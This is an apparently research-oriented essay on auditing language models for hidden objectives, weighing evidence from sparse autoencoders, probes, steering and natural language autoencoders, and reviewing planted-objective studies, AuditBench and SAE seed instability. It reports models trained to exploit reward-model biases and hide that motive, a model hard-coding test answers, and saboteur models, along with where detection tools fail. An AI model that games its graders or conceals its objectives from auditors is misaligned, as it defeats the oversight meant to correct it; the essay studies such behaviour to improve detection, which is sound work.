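One auditor might train ten SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. Because all ten share the same training text, layer, size and sparsity penalty, a concept that is rare in the text could be missing from every dictionary. Another auditor might use one SAE, one probe and one steering test. The SAE may lack a feature, the probe may have picked up an accidental pattern in its training examples, and the steering test may change behaviour through a side effect, but one of these failures gives little reason to expect another. If the correlation between readings is 0.8 in the first audit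 and 0.1 in the second (illustrative figures), the first audit's ten readings are equivalent to about 1.2 independent readings, and the second audit's three are equivalent to 2.5.

The second audit would lose much of its advantage if the auditor steered with the SAE's feature direction, or trained the probe on transcripts chosen because that feature was active. A mislabelled feature could then cause errors in all of the methods.

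The auditor has to estimate the correlation from cases where the right answer is known, such as planted-concept tests. Two accurate methods will often agree simply because both are right, and this is no reason to discount them. The formula also leaves out any error that every method makes every time. Because such an error is constant, it doesn't affect the correlation, and averaging can't remove it.

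### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong thing to look for. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that their unusual shape caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. A force in living matter was another possible cause, but ground-up minerals also moved. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited a long series of such experiments as evidence that the fluid's molecules caused the motion.

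These experiments were far from independent. They shared most of their set-up, so a problem with the water or the lighting could have spoiled many of them at once. According to Schupbach, they were convincing anyway because each one ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. A new test therefore needs to differ from the old ones in the respect on which the rival explanation depends.

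This can be put as a likelihood ratio. Let E be the results so far, H the hypothesis the auditor is testing, H′ a rival that also explains E, and N the new result. The odds of H against H′ are multiplied by

Pr(N given H and E) / Pr(N given H′ and E)

In Schupbach's ideal case, the ratio's numerator is close to 1 and its denominator is close to 0, so the new result practically eliminates the rival hypothesis. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the new result doesn't help decide between the hypothesis and its rival, however different the new method is.

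Suppose an SAE feature labelled "deception" is active while a model lies to a user about a fraud case. An auditor thinks it equally likely that the feature tracks the model's own lying (H) and that it tracks deception as a topic (H′). Retraining the SAE from another random start would produce a similar feature with, say, 90% probability under either hypothesis, so finding one doesn't change the odds. The auditor then tests the original feature on transcripts in which the model lies about something dull, such as a shop's opening hours. The feature should be active with 80% probability under H but only 10% under H′. If it is active, the probability of H rises from 50% to 89%. If it is not, the probability falls to 18%.

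The more useful test here used the same SAE on different text. Retraining the SAE can rule out that the feature was an accident of one random start, but that was not the competing explanation being tested.

How much H gains overall depends on how plausible the rival was. If H and H′ each have a probability of 40% and all other explanations share the remaining 20%, eliminating H′ raises H to 67% and the others to a combined 33%, provided that the others predict the new result as well as H does. Some of these others may be explanations that nobody has thought of, and nobody can design a test to rule those out specifically. This is a reason to keep some variety among methods even on Schupbach's account. An auditor with a clear list of rivals should pick tests that separate them, and can use methods with weakly correlated errors to protect against explanations missing from the list.

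Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits cases like Brown's, but argues that it fails for many comparisons between theoretical models. If several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment will end it, the treatment's success in the real world can't explain those predictions unless the models are also adequate for answering the question. Harris notes that the same is true of ordinary measurements, since a person's weight explains the number on a bathroom scale only if the scale is working.

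An auditor's methods take readings from a real network, so they are closer to Brown's experiments than to the epidemic models. But the point about the scale still applies. A model's use of a concept explains an SAE reading only if the SAE can detect the concept. If the dictionary has no suitable feature, the auditor gets the reading "absent" whether or not the model uses the concept, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reading is no evidence of absence.

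### When the methods disagree

Auditors need a rule more when their methods disagree than when they agree. Stegenga argues that robustness, or agreement among independent methods, is least useful where scientists most need guidance. Such agreement may be enough to make a hypothesis probable, but it isn't necessary, since a hypothesis can be true when the evidence for it is mixed. Robustness therefore doesn't settle what to believe when methods conflict. Stegenga calls it "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem.

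Stegenga's example is a dispute over how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to believe that it spread only by close contact, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it unless they gave close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air, and could point to mathematical models and to a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger had infected many others. Adding more kinds of evidence had not settled the dispute. Health authorities still had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones, and British guidance appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how that evidence was weighed.

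Stegenga divides discordance into inconsistency and incongruity. Evidence is inconsistent when one method supports a claim and another supports its negation, as when a probe indicates deception and an SAE does not. It is incongruous when the results are not clearly about the same claim. For example, an SAE might show a feature for persuasion, a verbalizer might describe an effort to keep the user happy, and a steering test might change how often the model refuses requests. Treating all three as evidence about deception requires extra assumptions, each of which could be wrong. Results also differ in how striking they are, which makes it hard to compare one verbalizer description of a plan to hide something with a slightly raised probe score across thousands of transcripts.

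Different methods can agree on a result that is wrong. Early electron microscope images of bacteria prepared in several ways showed a bag-shaped structure inside the cells, the mesosome, which biologists now regard as an artifact. Stegenga takes this example from a case study by the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, which other scholars have disputed.

### Weigh, explain or suspend judgement

Stegenga objects that scientists lack a principled way to combine different kinds of evidence. One reply is that auditors have something close to such a method if they can run planted-concept tests. These tests measure each method's detection rate and false-alarm rate, which auditors can use to calculate a likelihood ratio for each reading and weight it accordingly.

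Suppose a probe indicates a hidden objective and an SAE does not. The probe detects 80% of planted objectives and gives false alarms on 10% of clean models, so its positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The SAE detects 30% and gives false alarms on 2%, so its negative reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.98, or 0.71. If the auditor starts from a 10% chance of a hidden objective, the probe's reading raises it to 47%, and the SAE's reading then lowers it to 39%, assuming the two methods' errors are independent. The SAE's reading changes the estimate little because the SAE misses most objectives. If it detected 95% of them, the same two readings would bring the chance down to 4.3%.

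This approach handles inconsistency better than incongruity, because the auditor must first decide what counts as a detection. It also depends on planted objectives resembling natural ones. Stegenga cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's observation that the highest-quality evidence is not always the most relevant. A planted-concept test is well controlled, but an objective that researchers trained into a model in a few days may be easier to find than one that developed over months of ordinary training. If so, the SAE's true detection rate is lower than the measured rate, and its negative result should count for even less.

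Another reply is to find out why the methods disagree, as in Wimsatt's fourth step. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, responds to Stegenga with examples from clinical research and defends robustness as an aim of inquiry. On this view, a conflict between methods gives researchers something to investigate. The mesosome supports this view too, because disagreement between sample preparations exposed the error. Schupbach, citing the philosopher Sylvia Culp, reports that scientists confirmed the mesosome was an artifact by showing that its presence depended on how they had prepared the sample.

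For a probe and an SAE, part of the investigation is simple arithmetic. If w is the probe's direction, its score for an activation h is w·h. With ĥ again standing for the SAE's reconstruction, the score splits exactly into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

The auditor can split the probe's score into a part that comes from what the SAE captured and a part that comes from what it left out, then check which part accounts for the difference in scores between honest and deceptive text. If the difference comes mostly from what the SAE left out, the SAE may have a coverage gap. If it comes mostly from what the SAE captured, the auditor can split that part by feature. The main contributors might be features for bluffing and white lies, in which case the dictionary divides the concept differently and there is no real conflict. They might also be features for the word "not", which would suggest that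 the probe gave a false reading.

When a probe detects lying but an SAE has no feature for it, the SAE may have a coverage gap. That explanation needs to be tested, because anyone could use it to dismiss a negative result they dislike, just as they could dismiss a positive one by blaming a faulty probe. If a coverage gap is the cause, an SAE trained on text with many examples of lying should have a feature for lying. If it still has none, a coverage gap is less likely, and the auditor should examine the probe more closely.

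The remaining reply is to suspend judgement. This is often the honest response, but someone will still release the model or hold it back, as the choice of masks illustrates. The auditor can calculate the probability of an objective under every plausible assumption about the methods and check whether the decision changes. In the example, the probability was 39% or 4.3%, depending on how good the SAE was. Both figures are well above the earlier threshold of about 1% for clearing a model, so both rule out release. Neither is high enough to accuse the developer of building a deceptive model. The auditor could therefore answer both questions without resolving the disagreement. If the range had run from 0.5% to 4%, the decision to release would depend on the SAE's detection rate, and the auditor would have to measure that rate more precisely before clearing the model.

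## A planted hidden objective that some tools found and others missed

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic set up a planted-concept test by giving a model a hidden objective and challenging other researchers to work out what was wrong with it. Later studies examined the same model with different tools, and some of the tools found the objective while others missed it.

### A model trained to please its grader

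Developers often train chatbots with the help of a reward model, a second AI that scores each reply as a human might. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about the mistakes could exploit them. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a tendency to exploit such mistakes. They invented 52 mistakes, or biases, that reward models might have. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even recipes for omelettes.

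The team first trained the model on AI-written documents that presented the 52 biases as real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, say the documents discussed a fictional University of Oxford study. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases in its replies and left the other five out of this training.

The model went on to show the five behaviours it had never practised. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model has learned that reward models rate them highly, so the team concluded that it had a general objective of getting high ratings from reward models rather than just 47 separate habits. Everyone has since graded audits of the model against this "known" objective. The model readily admitted to the objective at first, so the team also trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise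 such admissions.

### The blind auditing game

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. After each team had done some open-ended work, the organisers showed it one of the odd behaviours and asked for the root cause and any other behaviours that shared it. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

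Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Paper highlights march 25*, a digest of AI safety research, describes what each team was allowed to use. Two teams had SAEs and quickly found features related to reward-model bias. Another had no SAE but could search the training data and control how the model's replies began. It began a reply with a line from an imaginary private scratchpad about what the model should remember not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by bringing up reward models. The fourth team had only the access of an ordinary paying developer, and it failed.

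The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active SAE features and found one whose top examples were training documents about reward-model bias. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence as the query, brought up the same kind of documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving, so a search could match them by topic without extracting hidden knowledge from the model, as the SAE had appeared to do.

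The SAE did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the training data for similar text found only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model bias. Switching these features on and off showed that they contributed to the model adding chocolate. This is the strongest evidence in the game for a positive claim because it connects the concept to a particular behaviour.

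The game is weak evidence of how much SAEs help in general. The losing team lacked both an SAE and the training data, and a team without an SAE still won, so access to the data may have mattered more. Anthropic also warned that a real model might have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

### The same concept, present and absent

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. The win rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Both rates may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers had also used the game while developing it.

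Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents in this earlier study could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fictional documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The model and its planted objective were the same in both cases. An auditor of a real model has no list of incriminating documents to include, so the second SAE is probably closer to what an auditor would have.

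Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on generic text. Both read the same layer, just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that idea, and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was only a question about the model's hidden goal.

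The NLA result depended on the layer. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but did not mention reward models. Earlier work on the model had also found no reward-model-bias features at later layers. Perhaps the model uses the general idea of reward-model bias to choose a behaviour, and only the behaviour remains by the later layers, though nobody has shown this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also placed NLAs two-thirds of the way through other Claude models for their main quantitative tests, so an auditor who copied that choice here would have missed the concept.

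| Tool | Reward-model bias | What else the tool showed |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, training text included the fictional documents | Present | Documents about reward-model bias among a feature's top examples |
| SAE, generic text, just before the midpoint | Absent | Features for individual biases |
| NLA, generic text, just before the midpoint | Present | The Oxford study, in some descriptions |
| NLA, two-thirds of the way through | Absent | Descriptions of individual biases |

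A tool that can show a concept doesn't always lead to a successful audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave different sets of tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. A run counted as a win if the agent established that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented reward-model biases. According to Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

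When agents could search the training data, NLAs helped those that could search all of it, but not those that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional documents. The agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than the agents that could search everything, which mostly looked in the later training data because they expected misalignment to come from there. SAEs gave no reliable improvement with any set of tools.

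These win rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 13% because the agent was different and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

### What the verbalizer already knew

The NLA's training text did not include the fictional documents, but both of its halves began as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on them. The verbalizer, the half that writes the descriptions, might therefore name the Oxford study because of that earlier training, even if the activation contains nothing so specific.

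The layer result counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If the later-layer NLA also began as a copy of the audited model, it had the same memory, yet its output did not mention reward models. So something in the earlier-layer activations probably prompted the mentions, although it could have been a faint cue that the verbalizer filled out from memory.

The Oxford study doesn't exist, so a verbalizer could hardly have learned about it except from the audited model's training. A description that names the study is therefore good evidence that the audited model knows about it, which is close to what an agent had to establish to win. It is weaker evidence that the model relied on that knowledge while writing a particular recipe. To check this, an auditor would want a steering test like the one with the SAE features.

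A further check would be to initialize a second NLA from ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and apply it to the planted model's activations. Ordinary Haiku was not trained on the fictional documents, so if this NLA also described reward-model bias, the idea would have to be recoverable from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw signs that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

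An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training an oracle on the audited model could also make it worse at this task. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for specific concepts in oracles trained on the activations of models that had learned to hide a known concept. An auditor who initializes an oracle from the suspect model should therefore test it on planted concepts before drawing conclusions from what it fails to report.

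### What "no hidden objective found" would have meant

The team with only ordinary access could truthfully have reported that it found no hidden objective, which would have meant that the model did not reveal its motive in conversation, as it had been trained not to. The same report would have meant that no feature in the dictionary matched if it were based on the SAE trained on generic text, and that the concept did not appear in descriptions of that layer if it were based on the later-layer NLA. None of these results would have come close to showing that the model had no hidden objective.

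The phrase would also have left out useful evidence, because both tools that missed the concept still revealed individual biases. An auditor using either tool would have seen these biases but not their common cause. A model that puts chocolate in omelettes and has an internal feature for doing so deserves more investigation, whatever the auditor concludes about its objectives.

Success rates from planted-concept tests indicate how much a failed search should reassure anyone. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 10% of models have a hidden objective. If an audit detects a fraction d of them and never gives a false alarm, the chance that a model has one after the audit finds nothing is

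0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

False alarms would raise this chance, because fewer harmless models would pass. The table applies the formula to rates from the planted model and from AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' set of 56 planted models, as if each rate held for hidden objectives in general.

| Audit | Success rate | Chance of an objective after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without an NLA or training data | under 3% | over 9.7% |
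| Agent with an NLA, no training data | 12–15% | 8.6–8.9% |
| Single agent in the 2025 study | 13% | 8.8% |
| Pooled agents in the 2025 study | 42% | 6.1% |
| AuditBench agent, chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| AuditBench agent, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |

None of these audits would justify clearing a model under the earlier threshold of 1 in 101. If the starting probability of a hidden objective is 10%, even an audit with no false alarms would have to detect more than 91% of hidden objectives to meet that threshold.

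Repeating a weak audit could help. If every run had an independent 12% chance of success on every model with a hidden objective, 19 runs would together detect more than 91% of those models. But the 12% comes from one model and one well-chosen layer. If the NLA is at a layer where the concept does not appear, repeated runs are likely to fail for the same reason.

### Applying the three rules

Two of the four tools in the earlier table show reward-model bias and two do not. An auditor following the conjunctive rule, which requires every tool to show a concept, would wrongly leave the bias unreported. The rule does just as badly with whole audits. If an agent with an NLA and an agent without one both had to find the objective, the detection rate could not exceed the weaker agent's 3% ceiling.

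The disjunctive rule, under which a finding from one tool is enough, gives the right answer here. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the game had no harmless model on which a tool could raise a false alarm, so an auditor who called every model deceptive would also have been right.

The disjunctive rule also works only if the list includes a tool that can detect the concept. Suppose the auditor had just the generic SAE and the later-layer NLA. Both would give the reading "absent", so the auditor would report nothing under either the conjunctive or the disjunctive rule. Even the robustness rule could mislead the auditor. The two tools work in very different ways and fail for different reasons, so their agreement would look like good evidence of absence, even though the SAE had a coverage gap and the NLA was reading the wrong layer. Methods with unrelated weaknesses can still miss the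 same objective, and this will happen often when each method misses most objectives.

The robustness rule does better with all four readings because the auditor has to explain why some tools missed the concept. The generic SAE's miss looks like a coverage gap, because an SAE trained with the relevant documents does have the missing feature. The later NLA's miss fits the earlier finding that the feature is absent from later layers. Neither miss gives much reason to doubt the concept, and the steering test on the SAE features supports it independently of the NLA.

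This reconstruction benefits from hindsight. An auditor working with only the generic tools would have one NLA description of reward-model bias and two negative readings. Because NLAs often invent details, a sensible next step would be to check whether the description recurs across many tokens, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims were more often true. The auditor could then search the training data for "reward model", which would probably turn up the fictional documents. The verdict would depend on a lead that only one tool supplied, and an auditor following the conjunctive rule would have discarded that lead.

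### Detection rates across 56 models

A test with one planted objective can't establish how often tools detect hidden objectives in general. AuditBench covers 14 behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues planted each in several ways. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on chat transcripts demonstrating it. To make the models less likely to disclose the behaviour, they trained some to imitate replies that didn't disclose it, and others with a method that also penalised replies that did.

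These choices made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then by imitation, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on transcripts and then with penalties. Using the formula above, an auditor who found nothing would put the chance of an objective at 5.1% with the first rate and 8.0% with the second, but wouldn't know which rate applied to a real model. Nine of the 12 tools tested on the hardest models made the agent less successful than chat alone.

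The tools' success also varied with the behaviour. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. On models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no interpretability tool helped. A tool that had the model write the user's next message raised successes to 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the imagined users often claimed to work at Anthropic.

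This variation is a reason to accept a finding from any one tool. Another example involves Petri, a tool that tests a model in many simulated conversations. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs when given summaries of those conversations, and in 17 with chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 with chat alone. On these two behaviours together, each approach succeeded about 60% of the time. If runs on the same behaviour were independent, accepting a finding from either approach would succeed 85% of the time, and requiring both would succeed 36% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours to illustrate a contrast, so the gain from accepting either finding would usually be smaller.

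A tool may also miss a hidden behaviour because of how it was built, even when the underlying method can reveal it. In AuditBench, steering models toward honesty did more harm than good. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a retest on the models trained from documents, using a different steering method and a new set of examples to find the honesty direction. With the new method, the agent identified the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering.

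*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. With it, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models (89%) described their planted behaviour at least some of the time. That is slightly below the 91% needed to clear a model in the earlier calculation, and an occasional accurate report is useful only if the auditor can tell it from the false ones.

Sometimes the agent missed a behaviour even though its tool had picked up something relevant. For a model that cheated on coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. To combine tools, an auditor therefore needs to know the error rates of both the tools' readings and the whole investigation.

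AuditBench gives no comparable figure for false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and a run succeeds if any of the agent's ten guesses is correct. False alarms do occur, because honesty-steered models in the original benchmark often confessed to misalignment they did not have. Under the disjunctive rule, an auditor who believed such a confession would flag a harmless model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic alongside two benign ones. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The result is encouraging, but a method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would clear both about as often. The saboteurs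 were also easier to catch than the model in the auditing game, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

### How far planted objectives resemble natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because training on one narrow topic changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. The fictional documents also described the objective in plain language, which gave the successful teams something to search for and gave one SAE the examples it needed to learn a feature. A model that worked out for itself how to please its graders might have no such documents in its training data.

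In other respects, planted objectives could be harder to find than natural ones. Most natural quirks arise without training in concealment, and the AuditBench models often confessed before they received such training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that a planted model's interpretability depends strongly on the training method. So there may be no single adjustment that converts a detection rate for planted objectives into one for natural objectives.

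In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on natural behaviours. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

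Karvonen and colleagues then gave other AIs the original conversation and asked them to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some of these AIs could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models, although all three had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. The result held for predictors from three companies.

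The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but rarely connected them. The cause was explicit in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Much the same problem arose with the planted model, where the generic SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing that explained the chocolate.

The predictor in this experiment had to judge the cause of behaviour it could already see in the conversation, not find a hidden objective, which left less for a tool to add. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering, because a predictor that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that tools find natural objectives as often as planted ones. If the best AuditBench tool found natural objectives half as often, its success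 rate would fall from 58% to 29%, and the chance that a model in which it found nothing has a hidden objective would rise from 4.5% to 7.3%.

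## Training the same dictionary twice

The tools that disagreed about the planted objective differed in their training text, their layer or their whole approach. Two SAEs can disagree even when they share all of these. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers in the encoder and decoder at the start of training. Comparing two dictionaries that differ only in their seed gives an auditor an idea of how much disagreement to expect when nothing of substance has changed.

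### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Features have no fixed order in a dictionary, so the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm. It pairs every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

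Each feature has an encoder direction, which helps determine when it is active, as well as a decoder direction. Paulo and Belrose matched features separately by each direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. For a dictionary of about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller research model, the figure was 42%. Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M, an average of about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight.

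How much two training runs overlap depends heavily on the SAE's design. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, while the older ReLU design uses a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries were more stable, even at the same level of sparsity. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The average feature recurred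 in about 75% of them. This result is more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the test ignores encoder directions.

The table compares three designs at similar sparsity. The third, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature. The last column gives the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE design | Stable features | Unstable features | Variation explained |
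|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

An auditor could therefore get more agreement between seeds by switching to ReLU, but the dictionaries would then leave out more of what is in the activations. More training helps only partly, since the unstable share in the TopK dictionaries fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

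Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that features will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with a variant of TopK, 5 million tokens were enough for reconstruction close to the reference, but only 2% of features passed Paulo and Belrose's test for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed.

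Dictionaries can also appear to agree because they share a seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. If an auditor downloads several of these dictionaries and finds similar features in them, the shared seed may be the reason.

### Different features in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can have no features in common and still describe the same part of activation space. Suppose one dictionary has three features related to dishonesty, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has three with directions (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest cosine between features from the two dictionaries is 0.67, so none match at the 0.7 threshold. But each direction in the first dictionary is an exact combination of the three in the second, so the two sets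 span the same subspace, which is the set of all points reachable by combining the directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could cause instability by building artificial activations from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every dictionary, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time.

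The unstable features in GPT-2 followed a similar pattern. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of their subspace in one dictionary closely approximated the unstable features in others. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises in the same way. The subspace also has an effective size of around 60% of the activation space. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction, so some of the overlap would be expected by chance.

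### Concepts that appear only in a larger dictionary

Dictionaries of the same size can differ because of their seeds, and changing the size can add or remove concepts altogether. Anthropic researchers led by Adly Templeton saw this effect of size in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a summary of their work, the model recognized every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million features.

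To test whether a larger dictionary just divides the same information more finely, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature contained information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

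Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed activations noticeably worse when this phrase appeared. Larger dictionaries also tended to merge simple concepts into compound ones. For example, the researchers broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, Germany and fame. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic concepts, and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. Under the conjunctive rule, a correct finding from a larger dictionary could be rejected because a smaller one lacks the feature.

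### What each rule would keep

An auditor who applied the conjunctive rule to single features in two of the Llama dictionaries would discard 70% of each dictionary. The auditor would discard about 25% with the GPT-2 dictionaries, and less with ReLU. Adding more seeds makes the rule stricter. The table gives the chance that a feature passes the rule when an auditor trains three dictionaries, assuming that each new seed has the same independent chance of producing it.

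| Chance of appearing in one dictionary | In all three (conjunctive) | In at least one (disjunctive) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.7% | nearly 100% |
| 75% | 42.2% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 57.8% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Rare concepts are likely to be near the bottom of the table. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequently active features tended to appear in only one dictionary, and Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey. A hidden objective could easily be rare in the text used to train an SAE, even if it affects the model's behaviour in important situations.

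A rare concept may also be missing from every dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones. Neither rule helps when every dictionary misses a concept, and its absence from ten dictionaries would be little more evidence that the model lacks it than its absence from one.

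When seeds produce different features, the disjunctive rule finds many more concepts, but it also gives the auditor far more features to search. In each of Paulo and Belrose's nine small-model dictionaries, about 11,500 features had no match in the others. The total is over 100,000 unmatched features, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. Any of them could have a misleading label that mentions deception.

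An auditor is usually looking for a concept, though, and two dictionaries could each have a usable deception feature even if the directions differ too much to count as a match. Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested how well the best single feature in each dictionary identified concepts chosen in advance. The dictionaries trained on little data did about as well as the reference, despite sharing few features with it. Agreement on a concept can therefore be much higher than agreement on features. However, the concepts usually tested, such as sentiment and programming language, are much more common than a hidden objective is likely to be.

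The auditor can also apply the conjunctive rule to subspaces. In the three-feature example, the whole dishonesty subspace passes the rule even though no single feature does. On a real model, an auditor could take the features related to dishonesty in one dictionary and measure what fraction of each direction's squared length lies within the span of the related features in another. The auditor would need to compare the result with chance, which depends on the size of the subspace. The span of ten random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space would contain only about 1.3% of an arbitrary direction's squared length, so 80% would be striking. It would be much less striking for a subspace with 60% of the dimensions, where chance alone would give about 60%.

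This version of the rule is far less strict, but it supports a weaker claim. A shared subspace might contain lying, fiction and sarcasm, with the boundaries between them falling in different places in each dictionary. The auditor could report that both dictionaries represent something in that subspace, then use a probe or steering to test whether deception is part of it.

### Whether the lost features matter

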